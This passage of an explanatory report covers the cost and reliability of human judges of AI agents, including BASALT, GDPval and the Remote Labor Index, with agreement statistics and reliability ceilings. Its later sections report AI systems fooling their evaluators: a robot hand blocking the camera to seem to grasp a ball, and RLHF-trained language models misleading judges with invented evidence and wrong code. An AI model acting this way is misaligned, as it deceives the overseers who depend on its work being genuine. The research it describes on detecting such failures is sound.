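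Choosing informative pairs to compare, as BASALT's software did, is a safer way to save money. By the formula above, if one agent beats another 90% of the time, about ten decisive comparisons are enough to show that it is better, so further matches between the two would be largely wasted. It is unclear how much money this saved BASALT.

A researcher comparing only two systems can still choose which questions or worlds to test them on. Lee proves that choosing them selectively usually gains little. If the difference between the systems is spread across many kinds of question, no allocation does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. Concentrating on certain questions helps much only when most of the difference appears on a few of them.

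Automatic scores can also help choose which outputs people judge. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that having people judge a disproportionate share of some outputs produced larger gains in some datasets, but could make the estimate worse when the automatic score was confident and people's verdicts varied. They suggest starting by grouping outputs with similar scores and sampling from each group in proportion to its size.

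Some organisers have judges check only part of the work. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a contest between systems that answer questions and cite passages in support. Systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, and the organisers couldn't afford to have judges read them all. Judges checked only the first citation, which let them cover more topics. As a result, an irrelevant second citation doesn't lower a system's score.

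Lee recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive verdicts to find out whether a full study is affordable. In one of Lee's examples, a chatbot wins 56% of 50 verdicts, which implies that a full study would need about 730 verdicts for 90% power. But with only 50 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 42% to 70%. The second chatbot might be better, or the first might be so far ahead that 66 verdicts would be enough. A pilot of this size can reveal a large difference, but it gives a poor estimate of how many verdicts are needed to detect a small one.

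The most promising way to save money on BASALT is to reuse the 2022 comparisons. A new agent that played 90 matches on each task, as the average competitor did, would need 360 comparisons, costing about $1,750, or 12% of the original round's cost. Milani and colleagues have also published their judging website, so others don't have to build one.

Between those paid rounds, developers can check cheaply for signs of failure. Milani and colleagues suggest counting mouse clicks and presses of the movement keys. People building a house right-click about 180 times, mostly to place blocks, so developers can tell without watching the video that an agent that never right-clicks has built nothing. They warn against training on such counts, since an agent could easily learn to click 180 times without building a house.

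### When the judge has to be an expert

A worker who knows Minecraft can compare two waterfalls in five minutes. Comparing two legal briefs or engineering designs takes much longer. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI models on work from 44 occupations, experienced professionals took over an hour on average to make each comparison.

An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues value that time at $86, or about $47 an hour. They based this on each occupation's median wage, not on what they paid, and say it probably understates the cost of people this experienced. The hourly rate is close to the $44 that BASALT accidentally paid. On these figures, an expert comparison costs about ten times as much as a BASALT comparison, almost entirely because it takes longer.

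Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is expensive to build and run. For their main results, they collected nine comparisons per task for each model on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At an hour each, this is nearly a year of full-time work, worth about $94,000 at the estimated wage. Judging a model's work on a task also takes longer than doing the task, since a professional needs 6.7 hours on average to do one and the nine comparisons take at least nine hours.

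*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a study of freelance projects by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, got its verdicts faster. A judge took 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept a piece of work (the limit was 20) and 17.4 minutes to compare the work of two agents (the limit was 30). Three people judged each piece of work, so testing one agent on all 240 projects takes about 137 hours of judging.

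Eleven minutes is a very short time to judge projects that took professionals 29 hours on average. Judges could work this fast partly because they looked for major faults instead of using a detailed checklist, and in 2025 nearly all the work they judged had major faults. A judge can reject an eight-second video in moments when the client asked for eight minutes, but work that might be acceptable has to be checked properly.

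The cost per verdict should rise as agents improve. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as the work becomes more complex, and think the remedy may be more experienced judges and more time. They also audited all work that judges marked as a success, so the number of audits rises with the number of successes. The best agent at first succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six, and the best rate has since reached 15.8%, or about 38. The Center for AI Safety confirms that the benchmark is becoming more expensive to score as models improve, though it gives no figure.

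Running the agents may still cost more than judging their work. The Center for AI Safety caps computing costs at $50 per project for most agents and $150 for Anthropic's Fable 5. If Fable 5 reached its cap on all 240 projects, running it would cost $36,000. At GDPval's rate of $47 an hour, 137 hours of judging would cost about $6,400.

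## How far do judges agree with one another?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index pay three people to judge the same piece of work because one expert often rejects what another prefers. The value of the extra verdicts depends on how often judges disagree and why.

### The same numbers or similar results

Shah and colleagues call an evaluation replicable if running it again gives exactly the same scores, and reproducible if running it again gives similar and consistent results. Scoring videos with a program is usually replicable, but BASALT's judging is not, because a new group of people won't give exactly the same verdicts on the same matches. The organisers still expected it to be reproducible. They planned to collect enough matches to average out the variation, and to show judges example videos first, with an indication of how good each was.

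Some of an evaluation's results can be reproducible while others are not. Almost any panel would rank the human players of 2022 above the agents, but a second round of judging might well have changed the order of the top three teams of 2021.

Direct evidence is scarce because few researchers collect the same ratings twice. Cumlin (2026) knew of no public dataset with repeated ratings, so *Rho-Perfect* randomly split the raters of four existing datasets into halves and compared their average ratings. The correlation between the halves, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.80 for one set of speech recordings, 0.73 for films, 0.50 for the emotional intensity of songs and 0.30 for a second set of speech recordings. The second speech set had about nine ratings per recording in each half and the first had only four, so the number of judges doesn't explain the gap. A plausible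 explanation is that the recordings in the second set were closer to one another in quality.

### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure of consistency is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. However, this rate can be high for uninteresting reasons.

| | Judge B accepts | Judge B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A accepts | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Judge A rejects | 3 | 92 | 95 |
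| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The judges agree on 94 pieces. But two people who each accepted five pieces at random, without looking at any of them, would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the agreement rate and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For this table, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.37. If each judge had accepted half the work and they had still agreed on 94 pieces, kappa would be 0.88.

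Accurate judges can still have a low kappa when good work is rare. Judges who had a 97% chance of being right about each piece, and who made their mistakes independently, would produce the table above if two of the 100 pieces deserved acceptance, and the kappa of 0.88 if 50 did. The low kappa is still a useful warning, because when good work is this rare, about 60% of the pieces that even such a judge accepts should have been rejected.

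Kappa also depends on the scale, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what the judges were choosing between. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) compared a language model's marks for rewritten clinical trial entry criteria with those of ten experts. On a five-point scale, they reached a kappa of 0.69, weighted so that a two-point disagreement counted four times as much as a one-point disagreement. When the choice was whether to accept the text, kappa fell to 0.29. If one judge considers a text just good enough and another considers it just short of that, they differ only slightly on the five-point scale but disagree completely about whether to accept it. The kappa for acceptance is also much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.10 for the five-point scale.

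### GDPval: experts comparing professional work

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI has released 220 of them, five per occupation. People with long experience in each occupation based the tasks on their own work. For each task, the expert wrote a request, often with reference files, and supplied a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

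A different expert from the same occupation judges the AI model's attempt. She receives the request, the files and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the model and one by the human, then ranks them, with ties allowed, and explains her choice. Patwardhan and colleagues required experts to have at least four years of full-time experience, and about one applicant in ten qualified. The unlabelled work was not fully anonymous, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

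Experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, which Patwardhan and colleagues round to 71%. This isn't quite an agreement rate in the ordinary sense. They code a preference for the model's work as 1, a preference for the human's as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and calculate

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\big]$$

where H₁ and H₂ are two experts' verdicts on the same piece of work. Identical verdicts earn full credit, opposite preferences earn nothing, and a tie against a preference earns half. If one pair of verdicts in five were a tie against a preference, for example, a score of 70.8% would mean that 61% of pairs matched exactly and 19% were opposites.

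The paper reports no kappa, on the ground that kappa and similar statistics are less directly applicable to three ordered verdicts. This reason is weak, because weighted versions of kappa exist for ordered verdicts, and one of them gives half credit for the same near misses as the formula above. Experts who chose between the two pieces at random and never called a tie would score 50%, and using that as the chance level gives a kappa of 0.42. If all three verdicts were equally common, the chance level would be 56% and kappa would be 0.34. On either assumption, the experts agree much more than they would by chance but are still far from full agreement.

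Agreement was highest for the weakest models and lower for the stronger ones, whose results people care about most. GDPval gives two reasons: weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's, and experts seldom prefer it. The second reason partly reflects chance agreement, as in the table above. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. Two experts who picked it that often at random, with no ties, would agree 78% of the time, which is more than GDPval's overall figure. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, and chance raises agreement much less when the split is nearly even.

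Unclear instructions probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, since the experts judged 89% of the open tasks well specified. Most of it presumably comes from experts weighing different qualities against one another. Patwardhan and colleagues say that experts often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and the models had different strengths. Claude did well on layout and GPT-5 on following instructions.

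Experts sometimes reverse one another's verdicts. In a follow-up, researchers took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other experts how bad it was. The experts rated it catastrophic about 3% of the time and bad roughly 26% of the time. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", but 23% of the time they judged GPT-5's work better than the human's. The true rate of reversal may be higher, because the researchers' form had reviewers classify the work as a kind of failure, so they had to contradict the first expert to say that it wasn't one.

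GDPval's overall results are much steadier than its individual verdicts. Each model gets nine verdicts on each of the 220 tasks. For a win rate near 50%, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if all the verdicts were independent and 3.4 if the nine verdicts on a task were always identical. The real figure lies between the two, so a repeat with new experts would give each model a similar win rate, even though many individual verdicts would change. How ties are counted matters more, and Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard has separate figures for wins and for wins plus ties.

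### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Most come from freelancers who sold the researchers the client's brief, input files and finished product from a past job. The median project had cost $200 and taken 11.5 hours.

Judges compare an AI agent's work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts: unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable, or acceptable and better than the freelancer's. The majority of three judges decides. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. They also told judges to hold the AI to the standard that the original client had accepted, so the AI's work could have a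 minor flaw if the freelancer's did.

Judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether the work was acceptable, compared with 71% in GDPval. The higher figure doesn't show that these judges were more reliable, because the best agent in the study succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time.

The judges were probably better than that comparison suggests. The 2.5% is the share of work accepted after voting and an audit. Individual judges must have accepted a little more, because they disagreed too often for each to have accepted only 2.5%. If each accepted 3% of the work, an agreement rate of 94.4% implies a kappa of about 0.04, and if each accepted 5%, about 0.41. The agreement rate is therefore almost no guide to how well the judges could recognise acceptable work.

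Two other checks are more informative. The first is the audit of every acceptance, since those are the right judgments to check when good work is rare. In the second, two of the researchers rejudged 50 randomly chosen projects and found no case in which a judge had wrongly rejected the AI's work. With only 50 projects, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, which would mean that the best agent had really succeeded on about 8% of the projects instead of 2.5%.

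The study also had judges compare the work of two AI agents and say which was closer to being acceptable, or that they were equally close. Agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with the 33% expected if judges picked among the three answers at random. Judges chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time. If both figures refer to pairs of judges, then in the remaining 37.2% of cases one judge preferred an agent's work and the other called a tie. GDPval's formula would give half credit for those cases and score the judges at 75.5%, slightly above GDPval's own experts. The formula favors judges who often call ties, because a tie always earns at least half credit.

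The gap between 94% and 71% therefore has little to do with better judges. In 2025, most of the agents' work had obvious faults, and people readily agree that a client won't pay for a corrupted file. Judging which of two flawed animations is closer to acceptable is a matter of degree, like most of the comparisons in GDPval. The judges also knew which piece was the freelancer's, whereas GDPval's experts were not supposed to know. That may have made it easier for them to agree, though it didn't necessarily make their judgments more accurate.

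The Center for AI Safety has since reported an agent with a 15.8% success rate. Two judges who each accepted work at random at that rate would agree only 73% of the time. If judges agreed on 94% of that agent's projects, kappa would be about 0.8, which would be strong evidence that they can recognise acceptable work. They are unlikely to agree that often, because more of the projects are now close calls.

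### What does 71% say about accuracy?

Agreement is easy to measure, but what a researcher wants to know is how often judges are right. A simple model connects the two. Suppose that each comparison has one correct answer and no ties, that every judge is right with probability p, and that judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

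This gives p = 0.82. A majority of three is right if all three judges are, or if exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.92$$

Under this model, using three judges instead of one cuts the error rate from 18% to 8%, and using five would cut it to about 4%. Agreement of 71% is fairly good under the same model.

The equation has a second solution, p = 0.18, because judges who are wrong 82% of the time agree with one another as often as judges who are right 82% of the time. Nobody believes GDPval's experts are that bad, but the evidence against it is their experience and the quality of their explanations, not the 71% agreement rate.

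The model also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that 42% of comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other 58% are so close that judges guess at random. Two judges again agree 71% of the time (42% plus half of 58%). But now a single judge is right 71% of the time, and a majority of three is no more accurate, because a majority of random guesses is still right only half the time.

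| | All comparisons equally hard | 42% easy, 58% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges agree | 71% | 71% |
| All three judges agree | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| One judge is right | 82% | 71% |
| A majority of three is right | 92% | 71% |

We can't tell which column is closer to the truth from three verdicts per comparison, because when there are only two possible verdicts, the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous panels. That would take larger panels. With twenty judges on each comparison, most votes would split roughly 16 to 4 if the first column were right, and would be either unanimous or close to 10 to 10 if the second were. Real tasks surely lie between these extremes. Agreement was higher for weak models, which suggests that difficulty varies, and if it does, 92% is too optimistic.

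Extra votes also help less when judges make the same mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges share. The calculation is meaningless if a comparison has no correct answer.

### Carelessness, skill and taste

Judges can disagree for different reasons, and a majority vote deals with some of them better than others. Carelessness is the easiest to deal with. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) lists it, along with fatigue and misunderstanding, among the reasons human marks contain errors. Some careless judges are easy to spot, such as the BASALT workers whom Milani and colleagues removed for giving the same answer to every task. A tired judge who occasionally clicks the wrong button is harder to catch, but her mistakes are as likely to favour one agent as the other, so they average out over many verdicts.

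Judges also differ in skill. A Minecraft player may overlook a badly placed door that an architect would notice. If less skilled judges recognize the same qualities as experts, but less reliably, using more of them makes up for their lower skill. BASALT and other projects that use crowd workers rely on this assumption.

Crowd workers may also respond to entirely different qualities than experts do. SummEval, which Alexander Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021, contains 1,600 summaries of news articles written by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that the two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.01 to 0.07).

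Each crowd worker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the workers weren't answering at random. But their ratings depended on which article a summary came from, and hardly at all on which system wrote it. The system explained about 1% of the variation in the crowd's ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings. Hiring more crowd workers would have made the average steadier but no more useful for comparing the systems.

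The crowd workers had a Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of judges, of 0.49, while the experts had 0.41 in their first round. Someone choosing between the groups by internal agreement might therefore have picked the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second round, when they could see one another's first-round scores. Some of that rise may come from experts noticing real faults that a colleague had caught, and some from experts moving towards the majority. A similar question arises with the Remote Labor Index, which revised its instructions and audited its judges until agreement reached at least 85% on a sample of projects. Clearer instructions can make judges more accurate, but they can also teach everyone to make the same choice in doubtful cases.

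Narayanan notes that neither group has been proved right. The two groups also followed different procedures, so expertise may not fully explain the difference. In a similar case from machine translation that same year, Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators assess translations that crowd workers had already scored, and the two methods produced substantially different rankings of the translation systems.

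Differences in taste are even harder to handle, because no judge is making a mistake. Suppose a large group of judges compares two village houses, one plain and one covered in flowers, and chooses the plain one 60% of the time. Every judge might be torn and pick the plain house six times out of ten, or 60% of judges might always prefer plain houses while 40% always prefer flowers. In both cases, two randomly chosen judges agree 52% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 judges picks the plain house about 98% of the time. The vote is a sensible way to settle a close question in the first case, but in the second it almost always picks a house that 40% of people don't want.

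Judges may disagree because they are torn between the options or because their settled tastes differ. The agreement rate between judges can't distinguish these cases, but showing the same pair to the same judge again can. A judge who is torn repeats her choice only 52% of the time, while a judge with a settled taste always does. Without such a test, it is also hard to know why METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of patches that their own projects had merged. They may have been inattentive, or they may have had stricter standards than the colleagues who merged the patches.

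The Remote Labor Index tries to keep judges' own tastes out by asking what a reasonable client would accept instead of what the judge likes. This is a good question because it asks for a prediction, which can be wrong, rather than a preference. But reasonable clients have tastes too, and the judges have to imagine one of them. Shah and colleagues similarly concede that reasonable people may disagree about what is good for users, and that training AI systems on people's opinions about this can only match some particular person's view.

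### The ceiling for every other measure

Disagreement among judges also limits how well any other measure can appear to do. If the human verdicts contain errors, even a perfect score will fail to match them some of the time. Uto works this out for essay marks with a standard model from the theory of testing, in which judge j's mark for essay i is

$$X_{ij} = T_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here T is the true mark, meaning the average that the essay would get from the whole population of judges, and ε is that judge's error. The reliability ρ of a set of marks is the share of their variation that comes from T. A scorer that knew every T exactly would have a correlation with the marks of only

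$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

Averaging more judges raises the ceiling, because their errors partly cancel. If a single judge's marks have a reliability of ρ₁, the average of k judges has

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) reports extreme disagreement among people rating how safe a street looked in a photograph. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so with one rating per photograph, a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only 0.37. With ten ratings it would reach 0.78, and with twenty, 0.87.

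Uto shows that the agreement between two people, which researchers often treat as the best a machine could achieve, is too low a limit. In one of his simulations, two markers graded 1,000 essays from 0 to 10 and were typically off by about two marks. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.68, but the true marks scored 0.89 against the average of the two. Agreement between the markers was lower because both made errors, while a perfect scorer adds none of its own.

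The same holds for GDPval in the simple model where each expert is right 82% of the time. A perfect measure would agree with a single expert on 82% of comparisons and with a majority of three on 92%. An automatic grader that agreed with experts 71% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, would therefore be about as good as one expert and could still improve a lot.

The ceiling differs between sets of work, even with the same kind of judges. Cumlin calculated a ceiling of 0.95 for 2,500 speech recordings, but only 0.82 for the clean recordings, which had no added distortion, probably because they sounded more alike. A program that predicts speech quality reached 0.87 on the whole set and 0.62 on the clean recordings, so part of its lower score on clean recordings came from the ratings. Measures of AI agents will face the same problem as the agents' work gets closer to that of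 professionals. Judges will disagree more, which will lower the ceiling and make an equally good measure seem worse.

These calculations count every departure from the average as an error. Cumlin lists individual taste and standards as sources of noise, along with the time of day and when the rater last ate. A program at the ceiling would perfectly predict the average opinion of the two village houses, but its predictions would not show that 40% of people wanted the flowers.

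A high ceiling doesn't mean that the judges are measuring the right thing, either. For SummEval, Narayanan puts the ceiling at about 0.91 for the crowd workers' average ratings and between 0.85 and 0.98 for the experts', so by this test both groups provide excellent ground truth. Yet the experts' averages never score above 0.07 as predictions of the crowd's.

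## When are judges wrong in the same direction?

The crowd workers who rated the SummEval summaries agreed fairly well with one another, and so did the experts, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated. Either at least one group was wrong, or the two groups were answering different questions.

### Can a judge be mistaken?

A judge's verdict that a picture of a waterfall is scenic partly makes it scenic, because being scenic is largely a matter of how people respond. If nearly everyone who looks at the picture likes it, there is no further fact they could have missed. But a verdict that a program works is only evidence, because whether the program returns the right answers doesn't depend on how many judges approve of it.

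Most tasks mix the two. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, people who look at the pen can decide whether it suits the village, but they can miscount the animals inside. One way to separate the parts is to ask whether the judge would change her mind if she learned more about the same work. If she praises a village house and then learns that the agent trampled a farm off camera, she will probably withdraw the praise, so her verdict was partly evidence about things she hadn't seen. If she has watched everything, taken her time and still likes the house, it is hard to say what could correct her.

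### Why a larger panel doesn't help

Uto's model of essay marks defines the true mark as the average over the whole population of judges, so an error that everyone shares counts as part of the truth. That is reasonable for taste. Where there is a fact to get wrong, the model needs another term:

$$X_{ij} = T_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here T is the correct mark for piece i, b is the error that all judges share about that piece, and ε is judge j's own error, with variance σ². The average of k judges has a mean squared error of

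$$b_i^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

If the judges share an error of one mark and their independent errors have a standard deviation (σ) of two marks, the expected squared error is 5 for one judge, 2 for four judges and 1.04 for a hundred. It stays above 1 however large the panel. Reliability estimates based on the judges' agreement still approach their maximum as judges are added.

Taking a majority vote among people checking facts improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A single worker matched the labels of more careful human raters 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, matched them 80.6% of the time. If the sentences had been equally hard and the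 mistakes independent, a majority of five would have matched them about 90% of the time. Guessing on the hardest sentences could explain part of the shortfall. The rest would come from sentences on which most workers made the same mistake, which hiring more workers would not fix.

### Pleasing the judges in a contest

Shah and colleagues don't see a bias shared by the judges as a major problem for the BASALT competition, because contestants are meant to aim for favorable verdicts from the judges. Relying on those verdicts is a sound way to award a prize, since every contestant faces the same judges, who read the same task description.

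The position is weaker given the contest's wider purpose, which is to find methods that work on hard-to-specify problems outside Minecraft. If judges favour agents that move smoothly, the contest selects methods that produce smooth movement, and the mistake carries over when anyone applies the winning method elsewhere. Some of the conditions are also matters of fact, such as whether the agent harmed the village, which the 2022 form asked about. Judges could answer only from what the camera had shown, and many probably didn't watch the house videos in full.

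This probably did little damage in 2021 and 2022. Most agents were too clumsy to fool anyone, and contestants saw too few verdicts to learn the judges' weaknesses.

### A hand in front of the camera

An agent that trains on people's verdicts gets many more chances to find those weaknesses. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early system of this kind, built with DeepMind. A person watches two short clips and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to her choices and trains the agent on it, and she compares new clips as the agent's behaviour changes. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

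In another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, which tricked the evaluators into thinking it was holding the ball. A larger panel watching through the same camera would very likely have made the same mistake. Once someone had noticed the trick, it was easy to fix. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

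Judges can also miss things in long recordings. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *ViSTa Dataset*, warn that people who can't scrutinise every frame may approve of behaviour that only looks good. Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, discusses two forms of this problem. In "deceptive inflation", an agent makes its work look better than it is. In "overjustification", it spends too much effort on making good work visible. For example, a BASALT agent might spend so long displaying the walls of a house that it never builds the roof.

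### Confident wording

Judges who can see the whole text can still err in the same direction. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid those instructions from the crowd workers who checked the answers for errors. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves. Excluding refusals, the crowd workers and the researchers reported these rates of factual error.

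| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order from the researchers. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, but only about an eleventh as many in assertive ones. The samples are so small that the researchers' order could be due to chance. The widening gap between the two groups' error counts, from cautious to assertive answers, is harder to explain by chance, although the researchers' expectations could have biased their counts.

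Lack of time probably contributed. Workers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google and look for seven kinds of error, but their pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of answers.

*Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a language model's text sounded and the model's internal certainty. A confident tone was therefore a poor reason to trust these models, though it is often a sensible reason to trust people, who tend to hedge when they are unsure.

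### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when training rewards human approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a language model on a second model's predictions of human ratings. They compared each of two small language models before and after this training. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

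For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
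| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. In the first setting, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If judges who are right 41.5% of the time make their mistakes independently, taking a majority vote lowers accuracy further, to 37% with three judges and about 4% with 101.

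The judges tried as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540). But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

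A later ICLR Blogposts article by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how the models came to behave this way. They report that the training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. Training could therefore reward persuasiveness but do little to make the model more accurate. When they fixed this in the chatbot-preference setting and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges.

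Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that a reward model without the passage is realistic, because real judges can't check a long article in a few minutes either. This is a fair defence of the reward, but a weaker defence of shortening the passages, which kept the model itself from finding the answer. The human results still show that experienced people with money at stake can become easier to fool, but they are poor evidence of how often ordinary training causes this. The danger should be greatest where the system can't do the work correctly or the judges can't recognise correct work, and much smaller where being right is the easiest way to win approval.

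### Testing the judges

A researcher can measure shared errors by planting mistakes and counting how many the judges catch. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who reviewed an automatic judge's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of planted two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They also did not always act on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the automatic rating contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct.

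The answer key also needs checking. *Tampered ML* (2026) planted flaws in descriptions of machine-learning experiments, then asked people with graduate training to compare the original and altered versions with the differences highlighted. They confirmed 166 of 210 flaws and found the other 44 ambiguous or invalid. Of the 79 items that three leading AI models had all failed, they confirmed only 52. Anyone who tested judges on the unchecked items would have counted mistakes in the key as mistakes by the judges.

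Some answer keys consist of human verdicts. *CLExEval* (2026) collected 142 pieces of AI clinical reasoning that human experts had scored very low, and used them as known failures to test automatic judges. Such a set can't expose a mistake that the automatic judges share with the experts.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones that training produces. One detector, which uses a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model's wrong programs, it did little better than guessing.

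### Better questions, judges and outcomes

Asking judges directly about factual errors helps because an overall score can give those errors little weight. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But judges still need enough knowledge to recognize the errors. The workers who were asked directly about facts missed most of the errors in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors when an answer was paired with a different request, even though its facts were the same, so a bad general impression affected their judgments about facts.

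More careful judges can make a large difference. The researchers found nearly five times as many factual errors as the crowd workers did in answers written without instructions about style. But relevant experience alone doesn't guarantee much, as the Python students showed.

Measuring later outcomes avoids relying on the judge's impression. A program that looks correct can be run on dozens of tests or used daily for a year. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong. But outcomes arrive late and have other causes, and for a waterfall the only later outcome is whether people still like it.

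### Help from a model

Judges can also use an AI model to check work that is beyond them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own, the participants were right 55% of the time. After talking to a model that was right on 75% of the questions, they were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both sides beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

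A second experiment gave 106 freelancers a model's answers to 48 questions and far more time, about 20 minutes to research each question online. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, or 73% when the model also suggested what to look up. The model's answers were again right 75% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

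These experiments used models from 2023, but stronger models don't obviously make judging easier. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging study and concluded that its participants had probably benefited from knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

Jain and colleagues got better results by dividing the work between people and an AI fact-checker. The AI was right on 87.7% of the Gemini sentences, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

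Showing those people the search results and quotations that the AI had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%, which implies about 85% on the difficult sentences. Also showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. Even the evidence alone stopped helping as people gained practice, so a team that adopts this method has to keep testing whether it works.

### When people can no longer check

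The ground truth in that experiment still came from humans, the careful raters who had supplied the correct labels. But the AI matched those labels more often than ordinary raters did, so an ordinary rater's verdict was no longer the best available evidence of accuracy.

This can continue only while someone can do a better check. After that, a human verdict on a factual question is a measurement with an unknown error. Researchers can estimate the error on easier cases with known answers, but they have to assume that it carries over to harder ones, and training a model on human approval can make that assumption false.

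Matters of taste are different, because a waterfall that nobody likes looking at isn't scenic, however capable the AI that made it. When a task involves both fact and taste, evaluators can assess them separately. For BuildVillageHouse, a program could compare the village's blocks before and after to find possible damage, and people could judge whether the new house fits the village.

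## Can an automatic judge take the place of people?

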